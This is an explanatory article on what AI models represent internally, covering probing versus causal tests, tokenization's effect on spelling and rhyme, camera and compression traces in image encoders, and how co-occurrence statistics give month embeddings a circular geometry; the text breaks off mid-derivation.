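# How training data, objectives and input channels shape what AI systems represent

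## What does it mean for an AI system to represent something?

In machine learning, a representation is the pattern of numbers that an input produces inside a model. Most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the adjustable constants in this arithmetic, called parameters, by working through examples. A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and a sentence enters as a list of numbered word pieces. Each stage of the chain, called a layer, turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives the answer. Later layers work only with the numbers that earlier layers produce, and those numbers may differ a good deal from what the designers intended.

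It helps to divide the chain in two. Take an imaginary classifier that receives a photograph of a skin lesion and returns the probability that the lesion is malignant. Its encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a representation $h$, and its head turns $h$ into an answer $\hat{y}$:

$$h = f_\theta(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g_\phi(h)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the two parts. A deep network produces a representation at every layer, so where to divide it is a modelling choice, as the course text *Representation Learning* points out. The individual numbers in $h$ are activations. An embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for an item such as a word or an image, usually so that a program can compare items by the distance between their vectors. A language model first replaces each word piece with an embedding from a learned table, and its later layers produce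 activations that also depend on the surrounding words.

A good encoder makes the head's task simple. Many heads are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and apply a threshold, which is equivalent to drawing a straight boundary. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. No straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). An encoder that computes $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ maps the first two points to 1 and the other two to 0, so the head can separate them with a single threshold.

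Training usually adjusts both parts together. A quantity called the loss measures how far the answers are from the correct ones. For classifiers it is commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the lesion is malignant and the classifier returns 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; if it returns 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. For the encoder, the calculation runs through the representation:

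$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

So the loss acts on the encoder only through how $h$ affects the answer. No term in the formula directly rewards representing the lesion's shape or penalises representing a ruler that a doctor laid beside it. Properties that help the head lower the loss will tend to stay in $h$, whether or not a dermatologist would call them relevant, while other properties may be lost.

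### Feature, representation and computation

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) distinguish between features, representations and computations, which are easily confused. A feature is an abstract property of the input that matters to the task. It can be written as a function of the input: $z_{\text{cake}}(x)$ is 1 if the sentence $x$ contains the word "cake" and 0 otherwise. A representation is a pattern of activity (numbers inside the model) spread across the network's units. A computation is the model's outward behaviour, its mapping from inputs to outputs, described in terms of features.

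Their example is a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. If both outputs are correct on sentences outside the training data, the network computes both features. The two features also play the same computational role, because each one, once computed, determines exactly one output. But detecting a word is far easier than checking grammar, and the task does not determine how much of the representation each feature takes up.

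Lampinen and colleagues measure that share by predicting the activations from the feature:

$$R^2_z = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W z(x) - h(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$$

Here $W$ is the best linear fit, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $h$ is the activation minus its average. A value of 0.4 for "cake" would mean that the presence of the word accounts for 40 percent of the variation in activations across sentences. Grammaticality might account for 2 percent in the same network, even if the network's outputs for both features were perfect. Gaps like this appeared in the trained networks, and the simpler feature usually accounted for more of the variation.

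Other researchers use the words differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activation space, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. Lampinen and colleagues leave the causal condition out of their definition of a feature's representation for a practical reason, since they would otherwise have to verify it throughout training. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning applies "representation" so liberally that the word no longer picks out a useful kind of thing, and he cites an earlier remark that nearly any causal step between input and output now qualifies. This loose usage does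 little harm in engineering, but it becomes a problem when readers take a representation in the loose sense as evidence of one in a stronger sense.

### Decodable, used and true

"The classifier represents malignancy" can mean that someone could infer malignancy from the classifier's activations. It can also mean that the classifier's answer depends on the information about malignancy in those activations. Or it can mean that the activations correspond to malignancy itself rather than something that happened to accompany it in the training photographs. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the next.

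The usual test of the first claim is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, runs many labelled inputs through it, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from them:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change during this training, and $g$ converts the result into probabilities. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the feature is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A poor score is less informative, because the feature may be absent or may be encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A good score does not show that the model learned anything or that it relies on the feature. Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easiest feature with at least 98 percent accuracy from an untrained network.

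To test whether a model uses information, researchers change its activations and observe the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did both tests on a 12-layer vision transformer fine-tuned to count black shapes in synthetic images. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and carries one vector per patch through its layers, plus a summary vector from which the output head computes the answer. The researchers made pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and one with the square alone. They then copied single vectors from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, a method called activation patching.

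Copying the square's vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run at a middle layer changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained the same square. Probes recovered the count only weakly from the shapes' vectors at that depth. In the final layers, probes read the count from those vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the vectors did not change the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary vector with about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but that vector controlled the answer only in the last ones. Part of this follows from the design, since patch vectors have no path to the head after the last layer. One small model with tidy images cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that a vector can affect the answer when probes recover the count from it only weakly, and can have no effect when they recover it accurately.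 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for probes of a model's True/False answers, where many of the features that a probe weighted heavily were readouts with little influence on the answer.

Yetman combines information and use in a single account. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly enough and stays neutral on whether all of them are necessary. "Information" has its technical sense here:

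$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average surprise at a variable's value, so $I$ is how much knowing the feature $z$ reduces uncertainty about the state $R$. $I$ is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. This is one reason information alone cannot make one thing stand for another. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Its owner uses it to navigate the streets and does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. The use need not succeed. The map still represents the streets even if its owner always lines up the compass backwards and gets lost.

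Correspondence with the world is harder to establish. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss this using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state switches on when a dog is present and, in poor light, sometimes when a horse is. It might represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Both readings fit the same correlations, so correlation alone cannot decide between them. The second has the odd result that the state can never be wrong, because it stands for whatever triggers it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, rules this out with three criteria, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases as information, use and misrepresentation. Under the third, activations represent a property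 only if they can also misrepresent it.

One influential reply to Fodor holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, given the history that produced it and how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren draw on a version by Nicholas Shea in which learning can supply the history, so an artificial system needs no evolutionary past. This account improves on correlation, but it can leave open what a state in the lesion classifier represents. If every malignant lesion in the training photographs had a ruler beside it and no benign one did, a state that tracked the ruler would have lowered the loss as much as one that tracked malignancy, so the training history would favour neither reading. Testing the classifier on a photograph of a harmless mole next to a ruler would at least show which of the two the state tracks.

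Some researchers look to agreement between systems for evidence of correspondence. Two networks may have different numbers of units, with no unit in one matching any unit in the other, so representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. Researchers choose a set of items, say 100 photographs, and compute the distance between every pair inside each system, which gives two tables of 4,950 distances each. The similarity score is the correlation between the tables, often a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The score depends heavily on the items. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared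 speech representations with the measured acoustics of vowels in fifteen languages. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, but the gap they wanted to measure was only 0.0545. Even close agreement doesn't establish correspondence, since two lesion classifiers trained on the same clinic's photographs could agree because both track the ruler.

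Probes and patching explain a skin cancer classifier but do not by themselves explain the disease, so people who want to learn about the disease from the classifier need something more. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that a network can use meaningful information and predict accurately without being a scientific representation, meaning a model whose parts researchers can interpret and use to draw justified conclusions about the thing modelled.

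### What shapes a representation

The input channel, training data, categories, objective, architecture and optimizer together determine what $h$ contains. In the imaginary lesion classifier, changing any one of these could change the result even if the other five stayed fixed.

The input channel is everything between the world and the model's first layer. If software shrinks each photograph of skin until the fine pigment lines blur together, the encoder cannot recover them, because every layer depends only on the shrunken image. The channel can also add properties. For example, a phone's automatic colour correction might tint the skin according to the lighting in the room, and the encoder can then represent that tint.

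The training data determine which properties occur together. Suppose the clinic lays a ruler only beside lesions that already worry a doctor. The ruler then predicts the label, so an encoder that preserves it lowers the loss. If the clinic laid a ruler beside every lesion, the ruler would not help predict the label. *Representation Learning* similarly notes that if all the training images of a class share a background, training does not teach the model to ignore it.

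The label categories determine how fine the classifier's distinctions must be. With the two labels "benign" and "malignant", the loss can be equally low whether or not $h$ separates melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant. If the labels name the diagnosis, the classifier cannot do well without separating them. Other objectives use no labels. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of each photograph benefits from representing hair, skin texture and lighting, and representing malignancy helps only so far as it improves the prediction of the missing pixels.

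The architecture, meaning the layout of layers and their connections, limits which transformations the encoder can express. A network that processes small patches separately and averages the results could represent colour and texture but not the asymmetry of a whole outline. Architecture can also affect how strongly a network represents the features it is able to express. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' image tasks, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with added shortcut connections between layers represented shape most strongly.

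The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. Many parameter settings may fit the training photographs equally well, so two optimizers that start from the same random numbers can settle on different ones. One model might rely more on the lesion's colour and the other on its border. The optimizer's influence seems less regular than that of the data. Lampinen and colleagues found much the same biases under every optimizer until they added dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some optimizers then produced a slight bias toward the harder feature.

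Training data, objectives and input channels interact, and a change to one can cancel the effect of another. The ruler matters because it correlates with a label in the training data and because the camera's frame is wide enough to include it. If the software crops every photograph to the edge of the lesion, the ruler never reaches the encoder, however well it would have predicted the diagnosis.

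## What do the input channels leave out or add?

Cropping the ruler out of a lesion photograph works because no later layer has another route to it. Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be a property of the world, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. Let $X$ be the input that reaches the model's first layer, and let $Z$ be a representation that the model computes from $X$. Then

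$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is again the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a representation can't carry more information about the world than the input it came from. The proof is short. The information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y \mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The term $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ is the information $Z$ adds about $Y$ once $X$ is known. It is zero because the model computes $Z$ from $X$ alone. So $I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$. The last term is the information about $Y$ that the encoder discards, and it is never negative.

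Suppose a greyscale camera photographs only the lit lamp of a traffic light. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A red lamp with colour values (255, 0, 0) has a brightness of 76.2 and a green lamp with values (0, 130, 0) has a brightness of 76.3, so the camera stores both as 76. The image therefore doesn't show which colour was lit. If red and green are equally likely, no architecture, objective or amount of training will raise a model's accuracy at telling them apart above 50 percent.

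The inequality limits less than it may seem to, because $X$ includes everything in the input. If the camera's frame includes the whole signal, the position of the lit lamp shows which colour is lit. A greyscale model can then be right every time on signals with the usual layout, but it will fail on a signal with an unusual one. Training can also supply information that the channel leaves out. If red is lit 70 percent of the time, a model that always answers "red" is right 70 percent of the time without using the camera's input. A text-only model receives no colours as input, but its training text connects ripe tomatoes with red. This is one reason that text and image models could come to agree about which things are similar.

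Training can supply a fact that the input channel leaves out if the fact is the same on every occasion, such as the spelling of a word. It can't supply facts specific to the input, such as the number of keys in a photograph or the current state of a particular lamp.

### Letters

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the model does not receive the letters themselves. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. The tokenizer also splits long numbers, which affects how models represent quantities.

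*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" when the word starts a text. The model receives three numbers, say 496, 675 and 15717, and looks up an embedding for each. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" has two r's. Capitals, spaces and punctuation change how the word is split, so sixteen ways of writing it involve 22 distinct tokens, and the model has to learn the letters of each one.

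The tokenizer loses no information in the sense of the data processing inequality, because a program with the vocabulary table could turn the token numbers back into the exact text. But the model doesn't have the table, so it has to work out which characters each token contains from other text, such as words spelled out with hyphens, typing errors, and the same word split in different places. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier work by Kaushal and Mahowald that attributes much of what models learn about spelling to these different splits.

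Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, looked for where models store this knowledge. They asked four language models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters to spell out single tokens of at least five lowercase letters, after three worked examples. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 percent of its tokens perfectly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9 percent perfectly. All four got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time, but accuracy declined for later letters.

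To test whether each token's embedding contains its spelling, the researchers trained probes to predict each of the first five letters from the embedding alone, and scored them on tokens the probes had not seen. The probes were small neural networks, because linear probes had failed. In three models, the probes recovered the first letter with more than 80 percent accuracy and did steadily worse on later letters. In Amber, they did badly even on the first letter. The models themselves spelled much more accurately than the probes, and the gap was wider for later letters.

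The rest of the spelling appears only as the model runs. Hiraoka and Inui probed the activations at each layer just before the model wrote each letter, and found a layer where accuracy jumped, which in Llama 3 was a little under halfway up. In three of the four models, that layer also put the most attention weight on the original token. Near-perfect probe scores are expected in the last layers, because those activations are about to produce the letter. The poor scores on embeddings are more informative, but they don't prove that the letters are absent. An embedding identifies its token uniquely, so anything that has learned the token's spelling can look it up, but the spelling isn't encoded in a form that carries over from one token to another.

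This would explain why a model can spell "language" and still fail to say which letter comes fourth. Spelling a word in order is a well-practised routine, and other questions about the same letters need a different one. Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to measure how well models answer such questions. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection and asked seven models released in 2023 and 2024 four kinds of question about them.

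| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not write the word out letter by letter first. CharBench therefore tests what a model can do directly with its tokens, and its scores are weak evidence about current models that reason before answering.

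Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word went with wrong answers. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, the strongest predictor of failure on the position tasks was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. Longer tokens seem to make positions harder to identify, but correlations of that size account for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in correctness. For counting a letter, the number of tokens in the word had almost no correlation with correctness (0.01), while the true count had a stronger one (−0.34). These results don't rule out an effect of tokenization on counting, because every word in the benchmark went through a tokenizer, and comparing those words with each other can't show how the same model would do if it received letters.

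Rabe and colleagues ran something closer to that experiment. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order and gave one of each pair a spelling-aware embedding:

$$e_{\text{bee}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{RoPE}(e_{b_i}, i)\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the ordinary token embedding, $e_{b_i}$ is a learned embedding for the token's $i$-th byte (one byte per letter in plain English), RoPE rotates that vector by an amount that depends on its position, and $\alpha$ keeps the two halves about the same size. In a model of about 800 million parameters, adding the byte embeddings raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent at counting letters and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent at naming the letter in a given position. With or without them, the model reversed none of 100 words and tended to write them forwards. So access to the letters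 helps, but a model also needs a procedure for using them.

The new embeddings also lowered the general prediction error, by about as much as 8 percent more computation would have. Knowledge of spelling probably explains only part of that gain. When the researchers shuffled the table so that each token got the letters of another random token, the loss still fell from 2.912 to 2.901, most of the way to the 2.897 reached with the correct letters. The counting results are better evidence that the letters themselves matter.

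Training on a famous question can also hide the problem. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading chatbots answered the original strawberry question correctly but made mistakes on variants, including a misspelling with an extra r.

### Sound

Written text leaves out pronunciation, and English spelling only partly makes up for it. For example, "cough" and "tough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme. Text-only models have to infer pronunciation from spelling patterns and from text about sound. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested how well they do this. They collected 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, so that spelling alone would not reveal the rhyme, and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, then trained linear probes to tell the two sets apart.

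Probes for rhyme on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.8 percent accuracy about a fifth of the way up the network, compared with about 50 percent for random vectors. Putting slashes between the letters, which forces the tokenizer to pass them on one at a time, raised the score to 85.1 percent. In the much smaller GPT-2, it raised the score at a middle layer from 66.2 to 79.1 percent. ByT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model that receives raw bytes, reached 80.1 percent, about the same as Llama with ordinary tokens. These models also differ in training data and design, so comparing the same model with and without slashes is cleaner. That comparison covers only what a probe can read, however, and adding slashes did not reliably help when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhymed.

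Tokens also cut across syllables. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch by going through the gaps between a word's letters and counting how often the tokenizer and the syllables disagree about whether there is a break:

$$\text{STAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |b_i - c_i|$$

The score is the fraction of gaps between a word's letters where the tokenizer's cuts and the syllable breaks disagree. "Musical" has six gaps and the syllables mu-si-cal, so a tokenizer that produced mus-ical would disagree at three gaps and score 0.5. Words with poor alignment tended to have more related words in other languages, and the researchers conjecture that borrowed spellings contain letter sequences that tokenizers handle badly.

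A probe on one early layer of Llama 3.1 explained 94 percent of the variation in syllable count for words whose tokens match their syllables exactly, and 78 percent for badly matched words. Much of this gap could come from counting tokens rather than from alignment helping the model represent rhythm. If every token is a syllable, the number of syllables is the number of tokens, so a probe can get it right without any information about sound. In BERT, an older model, the probe scored 99.9 percent on aligned words at the input layer, before the network had done any processing. BERT's input embeddings include each token's position, so the probe could probably read the count from the position of the last token. Predicting the actual sounds of a word is a fairer test, and alignment gave Llama 3.1 a smaller advantage on it. In a middle layer, a probe explained 39 percent of the variation for aligned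 words and 35 percent for badly matched ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, training the finished model further on 4,200 examples. These included 1,200 exercises in rhyme, syllables and pronunciation written out in the phonetic alphabet. The rest were ordinary conversations, some with phonetic spellings added. The model improved on all three kinds of exercise for words it had not practised, while its scores on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test each fell by about one point. The tokenizer stayed the same. A word's usual pronunciation doesn't change from one sentence to the next, so more text could supply what the channel omits.

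### Traces of cameras and file formats

Input channels also add information. A photograph depends on the scene, the lens, the sensor and the software that saved the file, and the data processing inequality does not limit what an encoder may learn about the last three. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 image encoders for traces of the camera and software. Some had learned from labelled images. Others were self-supervised, which here means they had learned by comparing images with each other, without human labels. The rest, including OpenAI's CLIP, had learned to match images with their captions.

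In the first experiment, the researchers processed images from two standard collections in known ways: six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes, and four methods of calculating the new pixels when resizing. Many of these changes are hard or impossible to see. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the setting from each encoder's representation. On one of the collections, probes on caption-trained encoders could exceed 80 percent accuracy for compression, sharpening and size, where guessing would give 17, 33 and 33 percent. The resizing method was harder to identify, though probes on the best encoders still scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

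Cameras were harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier might identify a telephoto lens from the bird in the picture. Ramos and colleagues built a dataset called FlickrExif from 356,459 Flickr photographs, covering every month from January 2000 to August 2024, and used the camera details stored in each file as labels. The encoders received only the pixels. To suppress the subject matter, the researchers blanked out the central 95 percent of each image and kept a thin border. This severely impaired ordinary object recognition. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time. Every caption-trained encoder exceeded 20 percent from the border alone, and some passed 30, though this is far from reliable identification. Accuracy was higher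 without the mask, which suggests that subject matter also helps identify the camera.

A classifier can detect a faint signal that has little effect on anything else, so the researchers also checked whether camera type affects which images an encoder places close together. They found each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0 percent for one version of CLIP and 54.1 percent for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. DINOv2's share is slightly above the 50 percent expected if camera type made no difference and both types were equally common. The images were not masked, so some of CLIP's figure may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

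The second dataset, PairCams, removes that doubt because it shows each of 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once taken with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The 47 encoders had to match each photograph to its partner among the others. All of them did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query photograph. A model with a nearly perfect score in the easier condition could drop below 85 percent, which means that it sometimes ranked a photograph of a different object taken with a similar camera above one of the same object taken with the other camera.

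Processing traces can disturb classification in the same way. Ramos and colleagues gave each test image the label most common among its nearest training images. In the hardest arrangement, training images of the wrong classes had the same compression setting as the test image, and images of the right class had a different one. Caption-trained encoders lost the most accuracy, and compression reduced accuracy more than sharpening or resizing did. But when the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than with uniform processing. Traces do the most harm when they correlate with the image's class, as they can when hospitals with different scanners treat different kinds of patients.

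The researchers suspect that weak augmentation is a cause. Augmentation means altering training images, such as by changing their colours or blurring them, while keeping the target the same. An encoder that must treat a sharp and a blurred copy as the same image gains nothing by representing sharpness. Self-supervised training usually relies on heavy augmentation, and caption training usually doesn't. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. Augmentation greatly reduced the processing traces and their effect on classification. It reduced the camera traces less, and less consistently. Weak augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another family of caption-trained encoders, carries less information about JPEG compression even though it is trained without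 heavy augmentation. Other causes are hard to check because the training data behind many of these models is private.

### Simple visual mistakes in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 still make mistakes about images that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, 316 of them with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The exam includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed and that at least three of four people could answer, so it measures known weak spots rather than everyday performance.

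On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8 percent on the paper's main measure, which is much stricter. It is the probability that a model gets a whole family right in 16 attempts, four at each variant.

An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, read one failed response per question and model and attributed 73 percent of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). A second AI judge assigned the same cause in 84 percent of cases and put the visual share at 72 percent. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions in the original pool.

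Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, more effort added 26.0 points on reordering, reversing and editing strings, and 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably partly because tokens hide the letters in a word. A model that reasons in text can get around this by writing the word out one letter at a time, because it has learned the spelling, and then working on the letters. It can't have learned in training how many keys are on the ring in a new photograph.

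The exam doesn't show whether the image channel loses the keys or the model fails later. Kelly and colleagues sent the complete image files, and people could generally answer from the same images, so the files contained enough information. The failure could happen in at least three places between the file and the answer. The company's software may shrink the image until two keys merge. The encoder may preserve that there are keys but not how many. Or the activations may carry the number, but the part of the model that writes the answer may fail to use it. In the first two cases, reasoning from the damaged representation cannot recover the missing information, which fits the small gains. The third case also fits them if writing more words doesn't change how the model uses the image.

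Across all kinds of questions, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The same image presumably passes through the same channel each time, so an occasional right answer suggests that some of the information got through. This is weak evidence, because a model that can't distinguish four mugs from five will sometimes guess correctly, and in 40 percent of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

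Separating the three explanations would require experiments on individual parts of the system. Researchers could send the same image at several resolutions and see whether the errors change with the pixel count. They could also probe the encoder for the number of keys in the images where the answer was wrong. Finding the right number there would show that the input channel had delivered it.

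## How do patterns in the training data become structure inside a model?

The words "tomato" and "red" often appear near each other in text, a pattern called co-occurrence. A program can measure this without any knowledge of grammar or meaning by sliding a window along the text and counting the pairs of words inside it. These counts determine a surprising amount of the structure in word embeddings, including some that looks like knowledge of calendars and maps.

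### From counts to coordinates

Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is, since "the" appears near everything. A better measure compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if words fell at random. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the normalized co-occurrence matrix

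$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Each entry lies between −2 and 2. It is 0 if the two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. The researchers computed the matrix for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text and a window of 16 words on each side.

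The embedding program word2vec never builds this matrix. It goes through the text and moves the vectors of words that appear together closer to each other. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the result is approximately the solution of a simpler problem, which is to choose a vector $w_i$ for every word so that the products $w_i \cdot w_j$ match the entries $M_{ij}$ as closely as possible. Linear algebra gives the answer in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when $M$ multiplies it:

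$$M v = \lambda v$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much of the matrix its eigenvector accounts for. Each eigenvector becomes one axis of the embedding space, and word $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{|\lambda|}\,v_i$ on it. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the 1,000 axes with the largest $|\lambda|$.

### Why the months form a circle

Take a text with four season words, and suppose that a season's co-occurrence value is 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

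$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because the values depend only on the interval between two seasons. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves around the cycle. For example, multiplying $M$ by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so this wave has an eigenvalue of 0.8.

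| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The constant list has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every season the same coordinate. Subtracting the average embedding, which researchers call centring, removes it. The strongest remaining axes are the two waves at 0.8. After scaling each wave to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.8}$, winter lands at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons sit in calendar order on a circle with radius

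$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8}{4}} \approx 0.63$$

where $n$ is the number of words. The last wave raises winter and summer 0.22 above the plane of the circle and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. This bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle. The calculation contains no information about the calendar beyond the co-occurrence values.

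Twelve months work the same way, with waves that complete one, two or more cycles a year. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and a plot of the two strongest axes shows a circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the interval, using a smaller Wikipedia text of 17 million words. The average value for each interval explained 87 percent of the variation among individual pairs of months. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual embeddings (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

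Karkada and colleagues extend the mathematics to sequences that don't wrap around. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve. It has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about those years break the rule that only the interval between years matters. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest axes vary slowly across the map. Linear probes can read years and latitudes from embeddings because a weighted sum of these slow waves can approximate a straight line through time or space.

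### Erasing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from text that mentions two months together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice, they set every month–month entry in the matrix to 0, the value for unrelated words, and left the months' co-occurrence with other words unchanged. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings built from the edited matrix, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the erased values.

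The proposed explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year is then a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many observable ones. Suppose that word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$, and that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr]$$

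where $g$ is largest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If the time of year is the only link between the words, averaging over the year gives

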